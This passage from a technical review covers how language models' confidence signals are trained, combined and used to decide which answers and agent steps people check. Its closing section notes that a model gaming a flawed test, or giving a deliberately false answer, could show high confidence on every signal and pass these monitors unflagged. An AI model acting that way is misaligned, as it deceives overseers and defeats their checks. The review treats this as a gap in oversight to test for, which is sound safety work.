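Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ratings from three models before this training, and fewer than 5% were below 50%. In their analysis, the update to the logit $\eta_i$ of a possible rating is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing that rating, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the current average reward. A model that writes "30%" once in a thousand responses will barely learn from it, however good a rating it would have been.

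Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered the ECE but did not raise the AUROC over the course of training. The model had mostly moved probability among a few high values. In the final tests, however, its AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Accuracy on two mathematics sets differed by 39%, but average stated confidence differed by only about 10%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the grade of that answer. The model learns confidence ratings from both right and wrong answers, but learns reasoning only from right ones. RLCR then reached an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics and 0.71 on general questions, up from 0.69, and the ECE on general questions fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Fine-tuning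 alone transferred badly to general questions, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, although it nearly halved the ECE.

### Different targets before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to rate its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the early rating is 0.75 in all eight, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. The target for the late rating is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

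The choice of target matters more for the late rating. Training the early rating on single outcomes would only add noise, leaving the optimum at 75%. But training the late rating on the success rate would teach the model to output 75% for all eight answers, even if it could detect a mistake in two of the traces.

The early rating also had to be trained first. Its reward varied little among attempts at the same problem, so when the team trained everything together, the other rewards outweighed it and the model ended up using only a few rating values.

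With the 7B model, the late rating had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics, against 0.059 for the best method with a single rating. The team chose each method's checkpoint using the same test questions, which makes all these in-domain figures look better than they should. The ECE was 0.093 on GPQA's science questions and 0.082 on TriviaQA, but 0.296 on SimpleQA, where the model answered only 5% of questions correctly. Better calibration did not always come with better ranking, as the 7B model's AUROC on GPQA was 0.585 both before and after the training.

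Swapping the two targets raised the ECE on all three outside sets for both model sizes, which supports the argument for matching them. But a simpler baseline, with only a late rating trained on the success rate, had a higher AUROC than *CALIBER* in five of the six outside comparisons. A model cannot learn from that target to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The baseline's higher AUROC therefore suggests that even trained ratings mostly reflect question difficulty, much as Kim and Kang suspected of untrained ones.

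### Teaching Gemma to state its own consistency

Agreement between repeated samples is often informative about correctness, but measuring it takes a lot of compute. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in a single answer the confidence that repeated sampling would give. Before training, nearly 98% of the model's confidence ratings were at the top of the scale, and they predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701.

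Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence rating by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The pre-registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model errors. Almost every remaining target was therefore high, and the model learned to give high ratings. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, results that required stopping under the plan.

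Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model gave almost only two ratings, and was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. Training on wrong answers can't be the main reason, since accuracy fell just as much in the filtered run. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

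Cacioli set the training targets by counting right answers against the answer key, so they did not really measure sampling agreement, despite the paper's title. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times agrees with itself completely, but its target here was 5%. The ten-sample signal scored 0.999 for the same reason, and no overseer without the key could match that figure. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to state roughly whether it tends to get a question right. A probe on the untrained model's middle layer scored higher than the trained model's stated confidence, at 0.837.

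### Self-knowledge and token confidence

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They scored the replies with a version of d′:

$$d'_{\text{type2}}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrectly answered questions that it claimed to know. The measure reveals models that claim to know the answer whether or not they do. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results 91% of the time, but it claimed to know 96% of the answers and scored only 0.68 on the measure.

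The training method tries many small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn the most reward. A right answer earns one point, and an accurate claim about the answer earns another. If only the claim were rewarded, a model could earn the point by answering wrongly on purpose and admitting ignorance. Five open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. The gains carried over to other question sets, other languages and invented facts that the models had only just learned, so familiarity with the training questions can't explain all of the improvement.

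Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, studied token probabilities. They trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data. For four classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label. For three open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The AUROCs below are averages of their per-task results.

| Further training | ECE, all tasks | AUROC, label | AUROC, "Yes" |
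|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped, but the training data covered all seven test tasks and the yes-or-no question, so the gain is weak evidence about new tasks. The abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence is too strong, because GRPO hardly changed the ranking overall and DPO's main decline was on school mathematics. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so any damage from that would have been present before these experiments began.

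### When a signal becomes a target

In these experiments, whether optimising a confidence signal made it less informative depended on the reward. RLCR, which ties the model's confidence rating to a graded answer, improved how well the rating ranked correct answers above wrong ones on the training domain in experiments by Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, and in *CALIBER*. Rewards that ignored the rating did harm, and those that favoured a confident tone probably did too. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports better calibration after training on preferences built from gaps between token probabilities.

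If the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, a model trained on its grades still learns to be confident in such answers. Its confidence rating then fails on the errors the grader misses, where the overseer most needs another check.

A more serious risk arises if developers reward answers that clear an overseer's confidence threshold. The model can then earn more reward by raising its confidence, whether or not it is right. This risk is plausible but untested for every signal, because none of these studies trained a model that way. The table covers the more ordinary kinds of training.

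| Signal | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Shown: worse calibration | Mixed: ranking slightly worse in one study, about the same in another |
| Stated confidence | Shown: higher ratings and worse calibration in chat models | Shown in three of four studies: ranking close to chance |
| Sampling agreement | Shown: worse calibration | Suspected |
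| Trace confidence | Suspected | Suspected |
| Probes | Suspected | Suspected |

Ma and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning distorts a model's internal representations. Their evidence is that a classifier trained on the GRPO model's token statistics had an average AUROC of only 0.575. But plain token confidence scored 0.75 on the same model, so the classifier was probably poor. Testing the claim would require training the same kind of probe on the model before and after reinforcement learning. Until someone does that, leaving probes out of the reward is a sensible precaution, but it may not keep them accurate, since token confidence got worse in Ma and colleagues' experiment even though the reward didn't target it.

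## Tests of combined signals and their use in monitoring

No confidence signal has ranked answers best in every experiment, so an overseer may want to use several together. But adding a signal can make the ranking worse. Whether it helps depends on how informative each signal is, how much their errors overlap and how much weight each one gets.

### When a second signal helps

Suppose two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Signal $i$ averages $d_i$ higher on right answers. If one picks a right and a wrong answer at random, the difference between their scores has mean $d_i$ and variance 2, so

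$$\text{AUROC}_i = P(\text{difference}>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_i}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a separation $d$ of 0.95, and an AUROC of 0.65 to one of 0.54.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the signals among right answers alone, and among wrong answers alone. It measures how much noise they share. The weighted sum $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ then has a separation, in units of its own standard deviation, of

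$$D=\frac{w_1d_1+w_2d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+2\rho w_1w_2}},$$

and its AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt2)$. To find the best weights, set the derivative of $D$ with respect to $w_2$ to zero. Most terms cancel, which leaves $w_1(d_2-\rho d_1)=w_2(d_1-\rho d_2)$. Therefore

$$w_1:w_2=(d_1-\rho d_2):(d_2-\rho d_1),\qquad D^2=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2-2\rho d_1d_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The table applies these formulas to signals with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65.

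| Correlation $\rho$ | Best weights, stronger to weaker | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 : 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.57 | 1 : 0 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 1 : −0.42 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

When the correlation is 0.5, adding the weaker signal helps very little, even with the best weights, and a plain average does worse than the stronger signal alone. A plain average of these two signals beats the stronger one only if the correlation is below 0.23.

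The best weight for the weaker signal is zero when $\rho=d_2/d_1$, which is 0.57 here, because it then behaves like a copy of the stronger signal with extra noise. When $\rho$ is higher, the best weight is negative. The weaker signal is then a better guide to the noise in the stronger one than to correctness, so subtracting it removes some of that noise. The gain is small, though, and a negative weight fitted to a few hundred answers could easily be due to chance.

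The same formula gives a rough idea of what combining token and stated confidence would have achieved in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. For GPT-4o on four-option questions, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.55 with a correlation of 0.32, so the best combination stays at 0.75. For Gemma 3 on free-text trivia, they were 0.75 and 0.71 with a correlation of 0.29, and the best combination reaches about 0.78. (These correlations are over all answers, which makes them only a stand-in for $\rho$, and real confidence scores are rarely normal.)

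### Hedging, checking and stated confidence

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, combined stated confidence with a measure of hedging in the reasoning trace. They counted hedging markers $h$, such as "maybe", and checking markers $v$, such as "verify", and computed

$$\text{hedge ratio}=\frac{h}{v+1}.$$

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a hedge ratio of 2, while one with six hedges and five checks has a ratio of 1. The idea is that doubt is less worrying if the model then checks its work. The method puts stated confidence and the hedge ratio on a common scale by subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then subtracts the scaled hedge ratio from the scaled confidence, giving them equal weight. The method needs no graded answers. It builds each model's list of markers from 90 of that model's traces by finding phrases similar in meaning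 to a starting list.

The team tested seven reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. They had only summaries of the traces for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Signal | All 21 runs | Full traces (12 runs) | Summaries (9 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge ratio and stated confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
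| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The combination beat the better of its two parts by 0.039 on average, about what the normal model predicts for two equally good signals with a correlation of 0.4. Its advantage over the simpler combination with trace length was not statistically significant, and on summaries the simpler combination did slightly better.

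An overseer with graded answers would gain less from combining the signals than the average gain suggests, because they could use the answers to find the better signal for each run. Always picking the better of the two would give an average AUROC of 0.781, which is 0.009 below the combination. The combination beat both signals in 13 of the 21 runs, matched the better one in one run and did worse than it in seven. With trace length as a third option, picking the best single signal gives 0.793. Both averages slightly overstate how well single signals would do, because the best signal was picked using the test results. Adding the two signals seems most useful to someone who can't test which one works better on their task.

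For Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, the equally weighted sum of the hedge ratio and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.802 for the hedge ratio alone and 0.639 for stated confidence alone. Under the normal model, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the two signals. At that correlation, stated confidence should get less than a tenth of the hedge ratio's weight.

Traces with no hedging markers made up a quarter of the total, and 96.1% of them ended in a right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. One annotator re-examined the 54 apparent errors among them and judged only eight to be real, but nobody re-examined the answers marked right, so this audit could only raise the measured accuracy. The share of traces without hedging markers also varies widely by model, from 53% of Claude's to 0.9% of Gemini's.

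Pandey and colleagues turned this into a two-stage rule that accepts answers whose traces contain no hedges, then accepts any others whose combined score is above average. The rule accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right. These figures imply that the remaining 29% were right about 58% of the time and contained about 63% of all the errors. A random 29% of the answers would be expected to contain 29% of the errors.

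There is fairly good evidence that these results hold on new data for the scaling and the markers. In the main comparison, Pandey and colleagues scaled the signals with averages from the same runs they were scoring. Using averages from the 90 calibration traces instead lowered the area under the accuracy curve only from 0.899 to 0.894. When they built the marker lists from a different set of reasoning problems, the average AUROC fell by 0.003 for six of the models and by 0.040 for Gemini. But all the main tests used short answers that a program could grade, and nobody has tested whether the method still works if a model's style changes. For example, a prompt that discourages hedging could make every answer look safe.

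### Fitted weights in the grading of student answers

An overseer who has graded answers can fit the weight given to each signal instead of guessing it. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b marked 4,562 short student answers to science questions as right or wrong. The researchers recorded its stated confidence, the probability of its chosen label and its agreement across repeated samples. They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on 10% of the answers and tested it on the other 90%.

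The classifier also received the length of each student answer and, in one version, an estimate of how ambiguous the answer was. To estimate ambiguity, the researchers grouped the training answers by meaning and measured how much the human grades varied within each group. They then gave each new answer the value of its nearest group.

| Signal, after recalibration | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
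| Token confidence | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Combined, without the ambiguity estimate | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| Combined, with the ambiguity estimate | 0.138 | 0.044 |

Combining the signals improved the Brier score by 0.014 over the best single signal. Adding the ambiguity estimate, which is based on human grades of similar answers, improved it by a further 0.034, so most of the gain did not come from the model's own confidence signals. Agreement alone still had the lowest calibration error. Using the full combination to withhold the least certain 40% of answers raised accuracy from 70.4% on all answers to about 90% on the rest.

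The test used held-out answers, but it covered only one model, and the training and test answers came from the same pool of questions, so the result may not carry over to new questions. The classifier also learned to predict whether the student was right, not whether the model's grade was right. It could therefore correct some of the grades, so part of the improvement may come from better grading rather than better confidence.

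### The digits of a stated rating

A cheaper combination uses token probabilities to refine the stated rating itself. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it did not write. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the written number with its expected value:

$$c=\sum_{k=0}^{9}10k\,P(\text{tens}=k)+\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,P(\text{units}=k).$$

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the rating becomes 92.5 instead of 95. The formula treats the digits as independent, although the model's choice of the second can depend on the first. The error should be small because the tens digit affects the rating far more.

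On four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.661 to 0.670 and the area under the accuracy curve from 0.713 to 0.736. It used as many tokens as an ordinary rating, which is about 1.7 times as many as an answer with no rating. Averaging the ratings from four samples gave nearly the same area (0.734) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.678), but used 6.8 times as many tokens as an answer with no rating. Asking for the two best guesses, each with a rating, gave the highest AUROC (0.689).

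The small rise in AUROC probably better reflects how much information the digits add. The other area was calculated with the stepwise rule, which penalises ties, so breaking the ties in almost any way would have raised it somewhat.

The finer scale still helps when the overseer sets a threshold. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, an overseer had to withhold about 40% of the answers using the plain rating, but 28.1% using the expected value, which took 630 different values.

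### Asking the model to check its answer

Another option is to show a model its own answer and read the probability it assigns to "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this check with two versions of token confidence in five small models. One version averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option, and the other summed them. Both then converted the results into probabilities that sum to 1 across the options. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

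| Model and questions | Token confidence, averaged | Token confidence, summed | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

The check was much better than either version of token confidence on Qwen's science answers but worse than the summed version on misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well mark it as correct again when asked. Changing the wording of the request also raised the check's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 for Qwen2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA.

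Even the large gain on science questions did not always mean fewer wrong answers. The two versions of token confidence sometimes choose different answers, and Phalod applied the check to those chosen by the averaged version. Among the most confident half of Qwen's answers, 12.1% were wrong under the check and 14.8% under the summed version. Among the most confident 80%, the check did worse, with 27.1% wrong compared with 23.5%. The check ranked its set of answers better than the summed version ranked its own, but the check's set apparently contained more mistakes.

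TinyLlama's check has an AUROC of 0.363, which is below chance, so an overseer who added it with a positive weight would make the ranking worse and could detect the problem only with graded answers. Phalod compared the signals but did not combine them, so the best weight for the check is unknown in all of these cases.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

A conflict between signals is of little use as a warning unless one knows which signal is low. In the pharmacist's example, the model states 95% confidence in cephalexin but gives it a token probability of only 0.55, so the token probability is the low signal.

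Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Token confidence is high on 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Stated confidence is high on 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The two signals are independent among the right answers and also among the wrong ones.

| Token confidence | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
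| High | High | 448 | 40 | 8% |
| High | Low | 192 | 40 | 17% |
| Low | High | 112 | 60 | 35% |
| Low | Low | 48 | 60 | 56% |

The error rate is 25% when the signals disagree and 17% when they agree, so disagreement alone predicts errors poorly. The pharmacist's case belongs in the third row, where an error is fairly likely because the better signal is low. An error would be even more likely if both signals had been low.

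The normal model also implies that disagreement between the signals adds nothing to their best weighted sum. If the signals are equally good, the gap $x_1-x_2$ has the same distribution on right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If they aren't, the gap carries some information, but the weighted sum already includes it. Disagreement can add something only if the relationship between the signals and correctness is more complicated than the model assumes.

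There is little data on whether mismatches between stated confidence and sampling agreement follow a consistent pattern. Ghosh and colleagues tested this and found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high agreement, and nine with the reverse. But the 90 came from two combinations of model and question set, and the nine came from one. The imbalance arose mostly because the cut-off was 50%, which stated confidence rarely exceeded after recalibration.

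When the team instead measured the size of the mismatch, it averaged about zero and had no detectable link to the question's length or to whether the question contained a year, other digits or several named entities. These tests looked for features of questions that produce disagreement. An overseer would want to know whether disagreement predicts error once both signals are known, which these tests did not cover.

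### From signals to a review rule

A usable system starts with a fixed protocol, because the audits found that changes in prompts, rating formats and scoring contexts can reorder the signals. The overseer then needs graded answers from the actual task. With these, logistic regression can find the weights and turn the result into a probability at the same time:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2.$$

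This form is correct under the normal model, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are proportional to the best weights. It helps to calibrate each signal separately first, then enter it as log-odds so that the difference between 99% and 99.9% is not lost.

Multiplying the evidence from the calibrated signals would count any shared evidence twice. Suppose 80% of answers are right, or odds of 4 to 1. One signal gives an answer a 90% chance of being right (odds of 9) and the other gives it 60% (odds of 1.5). If the signals are independent, the combined odds are $4\times\frac{9}{4}\times\frac{1.5}{4}=3.4$, or 77%. If they overlap, the fitted weights should shrink one or both of these adjustments to the starting odds.

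The overseer should estimate how much the signals overlap within one task. In Ghosh and colleagues' audit, raw stated confidence and a probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after the team calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, mostly because both signals then reflected which sets were hard. Anyone who fitted weights for the signals on data from several tasks would partly be learning to tell the tasks apart.

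Fitting weights also takes a lot of data. With 300 graded answers, 60 of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. The difference in AUROC between two signals on the same answers can usually be estimated somewhat more precisely, but a gain of 0.01 would still be too small to detect. With so few answers, it is safer to use the best single signal unless the combination is clearly better on answers not used for fitting.

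### A worked threshold

The rule that weighs the cost of a check against the expected loss from an error, which Lin and colleagues trace to work by Chow in 1970, needs a small change if checks are imperfect. If a check costs $c$ and catches a share $r$ of errors, and an uncaught error costs $L$, then checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,r\,L>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{c}{rL}.$$

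Suppose a help desk uses a model to draft replies. A check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error leads to an hour of later work. Checking then saves time on average when the probability that a draft is correct is below $1-3/48$, or about 94%. If checks caught every error, the threshold would be 95%.

The desk can also buy ten extra samples for each reply, at a cost equivalent to 0.2 minutes. In its graded data, at least nine of the ten samples match the original answer 70% of the time when that answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The desk can use Bayes' rule to update its confidence after sampling, assuming that agreement is independent of the other signals once correctness is known.

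| Confidence before sampling | After high agreement | After low agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% | Accept either way, so don't sample |
| 92% | 98% | 81% | Sample, then accept or check |
| 60% | 84% | 36% | Check either way, so don't sample |

At 92% initial confidence, checking immediately takes 3 minutes. Sampling first takes 2.0 minutes on average: 0.2 for the samples, 1.0 for checks after low agreement and 0.8 lost to avoidable errors in replies accepted after high agreement. Sampling saves time only when the initial confidence is between about 83% and 97%. If agreement overlaps with the signals the desk already has, it will change the confidence less and the range will be narrower.

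When reviewers have limited time, they should start with the answers with the largest expected avoidable loss, $(1-p)rL$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, $r$ is the probability that review would prevent the loss from an error, and $L$ is the size of that loss. An answer about a drug dose with 95% confidence may need checking before one about opening hours with 60% confidence.

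Reviewers also need to check a random sample of accepted answers. Otherwise they would grade only the answers the system flagged as low-confidence, and nobody would notice if high-confidence errors became more common. If a random sample of 60 accepted answers contains no errors, the error rate among all accepted answers is probably below 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

Training can weaken a signal or change its scale, so after a model update the signal should be retested on the same graded questions before the old threshold is used again. A sudden change in the share of answers above the threshold gives an earlier warning and requires no grading, but a signal can stop ranking correct answers above incorrect ones while that share stays the same.

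### Confidence during long tasks

An agent's confidence has to be useful before the task ends, while someone can still step in. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed. They compared the answers with two other signals, the product of the agent's confidence ratings for each step so far and the step number alone. HotpotQA runs took about three steps, while ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent has to find and move objects, allowed up to 50.

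| Model and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step ratings | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number separates successful runs from failing ones well because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit. In short HotpotQA runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked runs no better than chance (0.495), and both of the model's own signals ranked them better.

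These AUROCs pool all the steps, which makes the ALFWorld results hard to apply. The step number is no help in choosing which of two agents to check when both are at step 20. Llama's score of 0.293 may also partly reflect timing. The model's average stated chance of success rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to more than 80% in the last ten, while a growing share of the runs still going were ones that would fail. That alone would push the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the ratings separated runs reasonably well at any given step.

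In Qwen's ALFWorld runs, the stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A single recalibration across all steps would hide these opposite errors, so an overseer should calibrate early and late steps separately. The ratings of individual steps, by contrast, were too low throughout.

On HotpotQA, 25 graded runs were enough to improve calibration in about three-quarters of random splits, but they hardly changed how well the confidence estimates separated successful runs from failures. For Llama in ALFWorld, recalibration brought the calibration error almost to zero by giving nearly every run the same low estimated chance of success.

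In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one also came early, about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to finishing as it had been before the error, measured by the steps still needed. But only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because the recovery had used up too many of the available steps.

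Repeated sampling is also harder to use when an agent works through many steps. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations, and rerunning a whole task may send a second email or delete another file. It makes more sense to reserve extra samples for steps that are hard or impossible to undo, and to take them before the agent acts.

Even an accurate estimate of failure doesn't determine when to intervene. Two runs may each have a 70% chance of failing, but a person could rescue one while the other is already lost. For a task whose success is worth $V$, intervention at cost $c$ is worthwhile if

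$$\big[P(\text{success}\mid\text{intervene})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{continue})\big]V>c.$$

Lin and colleagues recommend that monitoring target the intervention advantage, which is the gain in the probability of success when a person steps in. A confidence signal estimates only the probability of success without intervention. Estimating the probability with intervention requires records of what happened when people stepped in, ideally at randomly chosen moments, because people who intervene only in the worst runs will seem to achieve little.

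### Right answers and intended behaviour

Nearly all of these experiments concern honest errors, in which a model tries to answer correctly and fails. An overseer may also worry that a model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, but confidence signals are poor evidence of this. For example, a model that exploits a flaw in a test can be correctly confident that the grader will accept its answer.

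A model that gave a false answer to mislead someone could assign high probability to the answer's tokens, state 95% confidence and write a trace without hedging. The no-hedging rule would then accept the answer immediately. Sampling agreement would detect the deception only if the model behaved differently between runs.

Adding more signals doesn't solve this, because the weights come from graded examples of ordinary mistakes. A combined score of 97% means that 97% of similar answers in those examples were right. If the examples include no deliberate errors, it isn't known what the score means for such errors. Before relying on the score to detect them, an overseer would need to test it on cases where models are known to have acted against instructions and measure how often it flagged them. Until then, high confidence can justify skipping a check for ordinary mistakes, but not checks on what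 an agent is permitted to do or has done.
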